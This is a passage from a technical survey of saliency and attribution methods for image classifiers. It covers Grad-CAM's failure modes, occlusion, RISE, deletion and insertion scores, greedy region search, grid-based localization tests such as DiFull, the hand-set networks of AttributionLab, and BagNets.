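Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can fail in this way before any training. Their theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer of V kernels, a ReLU, max-pooling and a linear layer that cannot read the lower half of the grid. All other weights are random draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position p satisfies

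E[L(p)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

The feature maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after, and ‖m‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image patch under the kernel at p. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that can't affect the classifier's output.

The final ReLU accounts for much of this. Each channel's average gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum before the ReLU is zero on average. The ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem shows that scores in the unread half need not be zero, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM gives that half higher scores than the other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, and the experiment with the trained VGG is stronger evidence.

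### Exact over positions, inexact over pixels

HiResCAM gets a perfect score on the masked VGG even though its map omits pixels the network may have used. The map is zero below the fifth row of the grid, and the top five rows correspond to the first 80 rows of pixels. But the units in those five rows can depend on the first 170 rows of pixels. Even allowing for the blur from enlargement, the map leaves blank more than 80 rows of pixels that the network may have used. The test doesn't penalize this because it only counts scores in the 54 rows that cannot affect the network's output.

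Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the map because they assume that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Zhang and Günther reject this assumption for deep networks.

Because receptive fields in ResNet-50 overlap, blanking the 32-by-32-pixel tile under one position can change all 49 shares of the logit, so the logit may not fall by that position's share. BagNets limit the receptive field so that each tile can affect fewer shares.

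### CALM: the location as a hidden variable

The objections of Kim and colleagues to CAM led them to build the map into the classifier. Their design, class activation latent mapping (CALM), treats each picture as having one cue at an unknown position z of the final grid. One branch of the network estimates p(z|x), the probability that the cue in picture x is at z. Another estimates p(y|x, z), the probability of class y given a cue at z. The prediction is

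p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

and each term of the sum is the attribution score of one position. If the cue is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and the corresponding probabilities of "cat" are 0.9 and 0.2, the scores are 0.63 and 0.06. They add up to the predicted probability of 0.69 with no rescaling. Unlike a share of a logit, such a score doesn't change when all logits rise equally.

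CALM's training labels give the class but not the cue's position. One version of CALM maximizes the probability of the correct class. The other uses the expectation-maximization algorithm, in which the network's current estimate of the cue's position serves as a training target for the next step.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, such as fish crows and Brandt cormorants, which differ in the head and wing. For each pair, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the difference picked out the pixels of the differing parts. The mean average precision was 34.3% for CALM with expectation-maximization, 29.6% for CAM, 27.3% for the simpler version of CALM and 15.7% for integrated gradients. Subtracting the maps is a sensible way to remove evidence that the two species share. But the score still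 measures only how well the maps locate the differing parts, and a classifier might also use the water to tell a crow from a cormorant.

CALM also did better in a test that blurred the highest-scoring pixels and measured the loss of accuracy, though its margin was smaller on ImageNet than on the other two datasets. Training CALM with expectation-maximization lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4% but raised it on birds from 70.6% to 71.8%.

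Kim and colleagues describe a score as the probability that the cue was at z and the network predicted the class correctly. This is clearer than any description of a rescaled class activation map. However, z is a position in the feature grid of a ResNet-50, and the design does not ensure that the cue is in the pixels under that position.

### FA-CNN: channels that keep their order

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed FA-CNN to keep the order of channels from the first layer to the last, whereas in an ordinary network channel 5 of one layer has no particular relation to channel 5 of the next. They assign R channels to each class, about six in their larger networks. A class's score is the average of its R final feature maps over all positions, with no learned weights between the maps and the score.

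This makes Grad-CAM trivial to compute. The derivative of a class's score is the same positive constant for all its own channels and zero for every other channel. The activations are never negative, so the final ReLU has no effect. A class's Grad-CAM map is therefore the average of its R final feature maps, up to a constant factor. One forward pass gives the maps for all classes. The averaging error cannot occur at this layer because the weights don't vary with position.

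To keep channels aligned on the way up, Farvardin and Chapman limit how much each layer can change them. Layer L computes

X_L = ReLU( (1 − 1/L) · X_(L−1) + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_(L−1))) )

where F is the layer's convolutional block. The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, so the new material can add or subtract at most 1/L. After rescaling for depth and pooling, the feature maps of the 24-layer network change by at most 1/24 from one layer to the next. In a picture of a stork, the early maps for the stork's class also respond to the grass, and the later ones settle on the head and upper legs.

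The bound limits the size of the change but not which positions it comes from. F still combines neighbouring positions, so the receptive field grows with every layer. Carrying most of each value directly up to the same position may well help preserve location, but Farvardin and Chapman do not test this. Their "end-to-end alignment" from pixels to logits aligns channels, and the final map's relation to the pixels is as uncertain as that of any other Grad-CAM map.

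The design loses little accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FA-CNN reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 with the same minimal training and 83.4% for one with standard training.

FA-CNN's maps did less well than those of RISE and occlusion, two perturbation methods, which alter the picture and record how the output changes. Farvardin and Chapman used each map to choose which pixels to remove, then measured accuracy as they removed more. They describe the test as removing the most salient pixels first, but they interpret the results as if the least relevant pixels went first, so that higher accuracy means a better map. On that reading, RISE and occlusion were better than FA-CNN when up to 20% of the pixels were missing, and removing pixels according to their maps raised accuracy above its starting point. The methods were similar at 40 to 60%, and FA-CNN overtook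 occlusion beyond that. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that the perturbation methods do better early on because they produce negative scores, which identify pixels that count against the class, such as those of a trash can beside a shipping crate. FA-CNN's feature maps contain no negative values, so they cannot mark such pixels.

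## Occlusion and random masking

The methods described so far compute a map from a network's internal values, and the user then has to work out which pixels those values came from. Occlusion avoids this problem because the user covers a known part of the picture, runs the network again and records how far the logit falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* did this with a grey square to find out whether a classifier relied on the object or on its surroundings. In the cat example, covering the litter box would directly test whether the network relies on it.

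To make a map, the user moves the square across the picture in fixed steps and records the drop at each position. Each position requires one forward pass, and the method needs no access to the network's inner layers. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that a width of 35 gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. Even if a square of that width moves one pixel at a time, giving every pixel a value, each value is the joint effect of 1,225 pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values.

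### Single pixels and whole patches

In the four-pixel example, with zero as the replacement value, removing different regions has these effects:

| Pixels removed | Altered input | a | b | Drop in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 and x4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
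| x4 | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Removing a whole patch lowers the output by 1, which is what the patch contributes. Removing single pixels gives the map (0, 0, 1, −1). Both pixels in the left patch score 0 because either one is enough to keep a at 1. The same can happen in a photograph if the network needs only one of a cat's two ears. The location is certain in every row, since the user chose which pixels to change, but the drop in output measures only what a region adds to everything still visible.

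A larger square is more likely to cover both ears, but it also combines the effects of different regions. For example, a square over x2 and x3 causes a drop of 1, all of it due to x3.

The drop also depends on the replacement value. If the square has a value of 0.5, covering the left patch leaves x1 + x2 = 1, which still saturates a, so the output doesn't change. Covering the right patch still lowers the output by 1. The square's grey value is a baseline, so the user has to justify it like any other baseline.

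### Averaging over many masks

*RISE* (2018) deals with overlapping evidence by covering many regions at once. The method starts from a coarse grid, drops each cell with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. It repeats this to get thousands of masks M, multiplies the picture x by each, and gives pixel i the score

aᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ M) · Mᵢ ] / E[Mᵢ]

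Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E is the average over the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this is the mean output over the masks that keep pixel i, if one ignores the intermediate mask values that the enlargement creates.

If each mask in the four-pixel example keeps each pixel with probability 1/2, the RISE scores are (1.75, 1.75, 2.25, 1.25). A pixel that had no effect on the output would score 1.5, the mean output over all 16 masks. Subtracting this baseline gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25). The left patch now gets some credit because half of the masks that keep x1 remove x2. The raw scores add up to 7 while the output is 2, so RISE is not complete, and only the differences between its scores are meaningful.

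LIME and KernelSHAP also remove random sets of regions, but they fit a linear model to the results. As Gevaert and colleagues describe it, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It removes random subsets of these and fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients, giving more weight to altered pictures that stay close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is the score of all its pixels, so the map is no finer than the superpixels. KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which are the scores of the Shapley-Shubik method.

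With each pixel as its own region, the Shapley values in the four-pixel example are (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5), which sum to 2 and are therefore complete. An ordinary linear fit to all 16 altered inputs, equally weighted, gives the same values. Fitting only the inputs with at most one missing pixel gives (0, 0, 1, −1), as occlusion does, so the choice of weights determines whether the left patch appears. Exact Shapley values for 50 regions would require the output for 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) subsets, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them.

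### Deletion and insertion scores

Masking also supplies the most common test of attribution maps. The deletion score removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and averages the output along the way. The insertion score adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order. For a picture with N pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them as

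deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(only the top k pixels of x)

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The output f is usually the class probability. The original algorithm, described by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko in *Supplementary material for "RISE"*, removes pixels by setting them to zero, several at a time, until the whole picture is black.

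Integrated gradients ranks the four pixels x3, x1, x2, x4, with x1 and x2 tied. Deleting them in this order gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the deletion score is 0.5. Inserting them in this order gives 2, 3, 3 and 2, so the insertion score is 2.5. The occlusion map (0, 0, 1, −1) has the same ranking, so it gets the same scores, although it assigns zero to the left patch. Both tests depend only on the ranking, so they can't check whether the attributions have the right size.

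Results also depend on how the test removes pixels. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores that used the mean colour, blurring or random values. For insertion, the correlation between the mean-colour and random versions was only 0.54. Correlations between different kinds of test were mostly low, so the best method on one test may well do poorly on another.

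### Unnatural pictures and leaking shapes

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in most training sets, and the network may respond arbitrarily to the visual pattern made by the square's sharp edges. The output can therefore fall either because the square covered evidence or because the picture no longer resembles the training images. Gevaert and colleagues argue that using the mean colour or blurring can leave a pixel almost unchanged, the same weakness these replacements have as baselines, and that random values introduce even more fine detail. They remove at most 15% of the pixels to keep the images closer to real pictures.

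The shape of the mask can also reveal what it covers. If an attribution map follows the outline of a cat exactly, deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole. The output may stay high because the silhouette is still visible, and the test would then give an accurate map a poor score.

One remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training pictures and trains a new network on the result, so that grey areas are no longer unfamiliar. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. If the original classifier used only a cat's left ear, a map that highlights only that ear is faithful, but the retrained network can learn to use the right ear and lose no accuracy. Retraining also doesn't stop the shape of the deleted area from leaking the class, since the new network can learn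 to recognise silhouettes.

A newer test, ROAD, does not retrain the network. It fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, which estimates them from their surroundings and adds noise to make the edge of the mask harder to detect. I think this has the same problem with the killer whale as blurring. If the test removed pixels from the middle of the whale's black back, the imputation would nearly restore them, and the region would look unimportant.

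### Searching for the best order

If a good map is one whose ranking scores well on deletion and insertion, one can search for that ranking directly. Greedy search divides the image into n regions and builds up a set by repeatedly adding the region that most improves an objective. A common objective favors sets that produce a high output when only their regions are visible and a low output when only their regions are missing. Ranking all n regions means evaluating n(n + 1)/2 candidate sets with two forward passes each, so 100 regions require 10,100 passes.

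*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by not rescoring every region at every step. Each phase begins by scoring all remaining regions and accepting the best. The algorithm puts regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the best region's gain into a pool, discards very weak ones, and leaves the rest for the next phase. It then rescores only a small window of the pool (16 regions when the picture has 50) and ends the phase once the gains become too small.

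They tested it on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, which uses attention layers in place of convolutions.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

PhaseWin thus keeps 97% of greedy search's insertion score with half as many passes. The saving was larger for an object detector with 50 regions, where PhaseWin needed 537 passes and greedy search needed 2,549. For misclassified detections, Gu and colleagues report 477 passes instead of 10,100, but this compares PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. Their proof that the number of passes grows only linearly with n assumes that adding a region never lowers the objective, which is false for pixel x4 in the four-pixel example.

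Greedy search can also overlook regions that matter only together. Suppose the output is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both pixels at 1. Either pixel alone gives 0, so the search has no reason to add either one first. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, which is why the objective also counts removal. But if the output depends on having any two of three pixels, adding just one has no effect, and neither does removing just one, so the combined objective misses all three.

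*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with whole sets of regions. TRACE draws random sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest output, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tries the best groups in pairs. A greedy or PhaseWin ranking then starts from the best set.

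With 64 regions, starting greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion score on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868 and took fewer forward passes in total. On CLIP RN101, a convolutional network, the insertion score rose from 0.668 to 0.685, but the deletion score worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. This is probably because TRACE by default scores a set of regions only by the model's output when they are visible, not by its output when they are removed.

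### Training a network to predict the order

Schinagl and colleagues do the search during training. Their method, AHA, trains a second network, the explainer, to produce a map with a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend on sorting the regions by attribution, which gives no useful gradient because a small change in the attributions either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump. They therefore replace the sorted order with a table of how strongly each region belongs at each rank, and rescale it repeatedly to make every row and column sum to 1. Adding up the first k ranks gives a soft mask of the top k regions, through which gradients can pass.

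Optimizing single pixels could lead the explainer to exploit quirks of the classifier. To prevent this, Schinagl and colleagues rank the cells of a grid during training, vary the grid's size and position at random, and penalize isolated peaks.

On the ImageNet validation set, with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AHA reached an insertion score of 0.611 and a deletion score of 0.138, taking 0.016 seconds per picture. MDA, which optimizes the order separately for each picture, had the same insertion score and a deletion score of 0.156 but took 13.6 seconds. TIS, which removes sets of patches from the transformer's input, had a higher insertion score, 0.638, and took 1.2 seconds. Training AHA's explainer takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors and must be repeated for each new classifier. Including training, AHA takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 maps.

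AHA is faster than occlusion, but its maps are less trustworthy about location because it covers nothing in the picture it explains, and the score it gives to one pixel can depend on any other. An experiment by Schinagl and colleagues illustrates the risk. They fine-tuned the classifier on pictures in which a white circle marked every pair of sunglasses, but kept the old explainer. Its map showed general features of the class, and moved towards the circle only after a few further training steps on the picture, with gradients from the altered classifier. Three such steps also improve the ordinary results, to 0.649 for insertion and 0.12 for deletion, but raise the time to 0.55 seconds.

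### Optimizing the test

These methods do well on deletion and insertion partly because they optimize those scores, so their results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same scores would be for a method that had never used the test. A search may also find sets of regions that produce a high output for reasons unrelated to the intact picture. In the PhaseWin experiments, greedy search looked for evidence of the true class in pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified. The highest probability of the true class along the insertion path averaged 0.74, against 0.45 for RISE. The insertion score would be high whether the other regions had outweighed real evidence or the search had found an unnatural picture that happens to trigger the class.

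Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies, and average each score over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. They also report three checks that AHA was not trained on. AHA did best on ROAD, with a difference of 0.555 between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. MDA did better than AHA on the other two checks, which were a test that accounts for the size of the attributions and a measure of agreement with object outlines.

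The ROAD result makes it less likely that AHA merely exploits one kind of replacement. But ROAD removes pixels in order of their scores, so it is still close to the training objective, and agreement with outlines measures localization.

μ-fidelity is a more independent check. It compares the summed scores of regions with the effect of removing them, similar to Murphy and Shrestha's test. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the plain gradient reached 0.188, greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172, although the gradient's insertion score was only 0.440. Search may be at a disadvantage on this test because it produces a ranking, which has to be converted into scores.

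## Tests in which the relevant image region is known

Unlike deletion and insertion scores, a localization score doesn't require altering the image. But a map can get a high localization score without containing any information about the network.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) showed this in *READ* when they tested explanations of VideoMamba, a video classifier that reads image patches one after another into a running memory. They used 300 clips with boxes around the hands and objects. One of the maps they compared was a map of the frame's centre that was the same for every clip, class and network.

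| Map | Share of frames with the peak inside a box | Overlap of the top 25% with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM but weights each position separately, and MambaLRP adapts LRP to this kind of network. READ, Trędowicz and colleagues' method, splits the final memory state into contributions from the patches. The centre map equalled integrated gradients on the first measure and beat it on the second, because objects tend to appear near the middle of the frame. But when Trędowicz and colleagues subtracted deletion scores from insertion scores for patches within frames, the centre map scored 0.101, integrated gradients 0.205 and READ 0.364. A localization score on ordinary pictures is therefore hard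 to interpret without a centre map's score for comparison.

### The grid pointing game

Placing several pictures side by side removes the advantage of the centre. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, the evaluator joins n × n pictures of different classes into one image and computes a map for one of the classes. The score of cell i, which shows that class, is

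Lᵢ = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in all cells)

If the four cells of a 2-by-2 grid have positive attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first cell scores 6/10 = 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25, and so does a map concentrated evenly around the grid's centre, where the four cells meet.

The score ignores negative attributions, which can distort it. In the four-pixel example, integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 2, −1). Each patch contributes 1 to the output, but the positive attributions sum to 1 in the left patch and 2 in the right, so the patches score 0.33 and 0.67.

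A map can also score highly without being faithful. The convolutions run over the whole grid and the classifier pools the results from all positions, so every cell can affect every logit. Evaluators try to limit this by using only pictures that the network classifies with high confidence, but such pictures can still contain evidence for other classes. For example, if a picture has a logit of 12 for "terrier", 6 for "spaniel" and far less for everything else, the softmax gives "terrier" a probability of 0.998 despite the evidence for "spaniel".

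*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two kinds of dog in opposite corners, where the second dog affects the logit for the first. An attribution map that marks both dogs scores lower, though it may describe the network correctly.

### Disconnecting the other cells

Rao and colleagues changed the network so that some attributions would be provably wrong. In their DiFull test (short for "fully disconnect"), each picture in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classification head. This is equivalent to setting a kernel's weights to zero wherever the kernel overlaps another cell. The logit for the top left cell cannot depend on pixels outside that cell, so a faithful map must be blank in the rest of the grid. The bottom right cell shows a different picture of the same class as the top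 left, which reveals whether a method marks everything that resembles the class.

DiPart is a less strict version. It keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutions over the whole grid, so a cell's head can still receive information from neighbouring cells through its receptive field.

Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet18, both trained on ImageNet, on 2-by-2 grids of 448 by 448 pixels. They used only pictures that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. Each method produced 2,000 maps per setting. The pointing game used 500 grids with all four cells as targets, while DiFull and DiPart each used 1,000 grids with the top left and bottom right cells as targets.

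### Results on the two kinds of grid

On ordinary grids, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients all localized poorly at the input. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. On DiFull, the same methods scored almost perfectly because the derivative of the logit with respect to every disconnected pixel is zero by construction. The low scores on ordinary grids may come from noise or from real use of the other cells, and the pointing game can't be used to distinguish the two.

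The DiPart scores were close to the DiFull scores, and the gradient-based maps extended only a narrow strip beyond the target cell. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that influence is concentrated near the centre of the receptive field, at least on the scale of a 224-pixel cell.

Grad-CAM and most of its variants marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one was connected. These methods multiply each whole feature map by one number, so if a channel responds equally to both copies, the connected cell scores only 0.5. Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each location, avoided the error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found the same failure in a network where one region of the image could not affect the output.

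Occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected cell does not change the output. Its scores dropped slightly at deeper layers, where the occluding square is larger relative to a cell and overlaps the borders more. The square spans 16 of a cell's 224 pixels in width at the input, and 5 of 7 positions in the final grid of ResNet18.

RISE did poorly in all settings and layers. On DiFull, its maps localized well for about half of the images and were noisy for the rest. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, because a pixel outside the right cell gets credit whenever a mask keeps it along with pixels inside that cell. They used 1,000 masks per map and got similar results with 6,000 in a subset of the experiments.

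The RISE formula would produce errors even with unlimited masks, because it gives a pixel with no effect a score equal to the mean output instead of zero. If the output of the four-pixel example were b alone, the left patch would be disconnected from the output. With each pixel kept with probability 1/2, the RISE scores would still be (0.75, 0.75, 1.5, 0.5), and the right patch would have only 57% of the total.

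To avoid picking examples by hand, Rao and colleagues also sorted the maps by score and averaged them within percentile groups. In the lowest-scoring groups for ordinary grids, Grad-CAM and gradient times input at the final layer marked features that fitted the target class but lay in other cells. The network may have used these features, so some of the lowest-scoring maps may be faithful.

### Inside the right cell

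DiFull can prove that attribution is in the wrong cell, but it can't check how a method distributes attribution within the right one. In ResNet18, global average pooling directly follows the final convolutional layer, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position of the connected cell. The resulting map is a uniform square, which scores almost perfectly even though it doesn't show where in the picture the evidence was. Guided backpropagation also did well on DiFull, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized.

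The cells are also large. If a network shifted all its features thirty pixels to the left, a map drawn from its final grid would misplace a cat's ear, but most of the attribution would stay within the 224-pixel cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the attributions inside a cell.

### Comparison at equal depth

People usually apply Grad-CAM to the final convolutional layer, and gradient times input and integrated gradients to the pixels. Grad-CAM then has to explain only the short step from the feature maps to the logit, while the other two methods have to explain the entire network. Rao and colleagues argue that the first task is much easier, so a direct comparison is unfair. They therefore applied all the methods to the same layer and treated everything below it as fixed preprocessing. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional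 layer, and enlarged the coarser maps to the size of the grid.

At the final layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients localized about as well as Grad-CAM on ordinary grids. At the input, Grad-CAM and most of its variants marked edges in all four cells, and their median score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would score. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradient methods therefore came from the choice of layer.

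In ResNet18, the methods were bound to agree at the final convolutional layer. Gradient times input at that layer is HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM in networks with global average pooling, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same map. VGG11 has several dense layers above its final convolutional layer, so the methods could have differed there, which makes its results better evidence.

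Applying gradient times input at the final layer gives a map that localizes well and, unlike Grad-CAM, passes DiFull. But the map has only the resolution of that layer's grid, and, as with Grad-CAM, it is uncertain how positions in the map relate to pixels in the image.

### Smoothing a finished map

Rao and colleagues also tried to improve the maps at the input by blurring them with a Gaussian. The blur needs no further passes through the network. For a kernel K pixels wide, they used a standard deviation of K/4.

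Blurring helps because it lets positive and negative scores cancel before the pointing game discards the negative ones. In the four-pixel example, averaging the integrated gradients within each patch turns (0.5, 0.5, 2, −1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so each patch correctly gets half of the positive attribution. Rao and colleagues explain the benefit for gradient times input in a related way. In a ReLU network, its scores sum to the logit, apart from the biases. If units depend mainly on small neighbourhoods, the sum over a neighbourhood approximates that neighbourhood's contribution.

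On VGG11, integrated gradients at the input with a kernel of 257 pixels localized better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Rao and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the methods' localization scores in the pointing game. A high correlation means that the two methods do well on the same pictures.

| Method at the input, network | No smoothing | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
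|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Smoothing removes most of the detail of a pixel-level map. At K = 129, the standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of a tile in a ResNet's final grid, so the smoothed map is roughly as coarse as the Grad-CAM map it resembles. The blur also spreads some attribution across cell borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull scores.

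The method did better than SmoothGrad except with gradient times input on ResNet18, where smoothing brought no improvement. Rao and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies per image and used the best of several noise levels.

Rao and colleagues blame batch normalization, which ResNet18 has and VGG11 lacks. A batch normalization layer centres each channel's values on zero and rescales them, then applies a learned scale and bias. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, so it contributes 6. If the network first subtracts a mean of 5, the channel's value is −2 and its contribution is −4, and a bias of 10 restores the total to 6. Evidence for the class now has a negative score, and the map omits the bias that corrects it. Since the signs become nearly random, averaging neighbouring scores can't recover the local contribution.

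Kindermans and colleagues described this problem for shifted inputs, and here it occurs inside the network. Rao and colleagues tested their own explanation by repeating the experiment on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, and larger kernels again did not systematically improve the results. Smoothing still helped integrated gradients on ResNet18, probably because that method's scores add up to the full change in the logit, including the effect of the biases.

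### Larger networks and LRP

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks, including VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet. Gradient times input and integrated gradients again did steadily better when applied at layers closer to the final one, while Grad-CAM did well only near the final layer. Smoothing raised the rank correlation between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

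The extension also covers LRP. With the epsilon rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers, LRP localized well at every depth, including the input, and did best overall. This result depends heavily on the rule. When Rao and colleagues used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers instead, localization at the input was poor for γ up to 0.01 and good for γ of 0.1 or more.

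Rao and colleagues suggest that suppressing negative contributions preserves the sign of the relevance as it passes from the final layer back to the input. The positive scores at the input then lie in roughly the same places as in the final layer's grid, where localization is easy. If so, the high localization score at the input largely repeats the final layer's result, and the map leaves out the negative contributions in between.

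LRP also did almost perfectly on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues constructed an equivalent network on which it fails. They inserted a layer with two extra units. One sums the activations of the disconnected cells, and the other computes the negative of that sum. The next layer gives both units the same weight, so they cancel and the logit is unchanged. But the positive-only rule ignores the negative unit and sends relevance to the positive one. If the connected cell contributes 2 to a unit and the extra units contribute 98 and −98, the disconnected cells receive 98% of the relevance.

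Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but the example shows that a good DiFull score for LRP holds only for the particular way the network is written. Rao and colleagues now describe a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Checking scores within a region requires knowing what each pixel contributes. A trained network may not use every relevant feature, so synthetic pictures with known relevant features aren't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while relying only on the objects at the edge.

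For *AttributionLab*, they therefore set the weights by hand. The main network finds the most common of several foreground colours in a picture. For whole numbers x and i, it uses the function

above(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

which is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N)) is 1 only if x = N. Three such detectors, one for each of the red, green and blue values, identify a colour, and the logit for the colour is the number of pixels that have it. Each of these pixels contributes equally.

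Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. They required the harmonic mean of the two, called the F1 score, to be at least 0.5. A map that marked only one of 100 relevant pixels could score perfectly on DiFull, but it would fail this test because its precision of 1 and recall of 0.01 give an F1 score of about 0.02.

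Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour (a dark grey with all three colour values at 20) and failed when it was black. The test's design favours the true baseline, because background pixels then equal the baseline and integrated gradients gives them exactly zero, the correct attribution in this test.

Whether LIME passed depended on the algorithm that divided the image into superpixels. Grad-CAM passed when only positive contributions were counted and the reference map was blurred to match the coarseness of Grad-CAM's map, but enlarging Grad-CAM's map made it less precise.

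A method that fails the test is unfaithful for at least one network of this type, but a pass proves little about trained networks. The hand-set network's logits are plain counts, so it is clear how to divide them among the pixels. But in a saturated patch, as in the four-pixel example, the weights don't determine how to divide the credit, so a rule has to be chosen.

Knowing the relevant region also lets researchers test the deletion and insertion scores themselves. Zhang and colleagues built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, through extra channels with random connections. They ranked the attribution methods by insertion score and compared this ranking with one based on the known relevant pixels. The rank correlation was 0.42 for the first version and 0.02 for the second. For the deletion score, the correlation fell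 from 0.61 to 0.47. In this network, at least, unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours were enough to make the insertion score useless for ranking methods.

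## BagNets: classifying from small patches

In *AttributionLab*, each pixel's contribution is known because Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand, which limits the networks to simple tasks such as counting colours. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, trained a network on ordinary photographs. Its structure gives each small patch of a picture an exact share of the logit. They called it a BagNet, after the bag-of-features models that were common before deep learning. Those models classified a picture by counting local visual features and ignored how the features were arranged.

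### Keeping the receptive field small

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 kernels replaced by 1-by-1 kernels and a few strides changed. A 1-by-1 kernel does not use neighbouring positions, so adding these layers deepens the network without enlarging the image patch that each output depends on.

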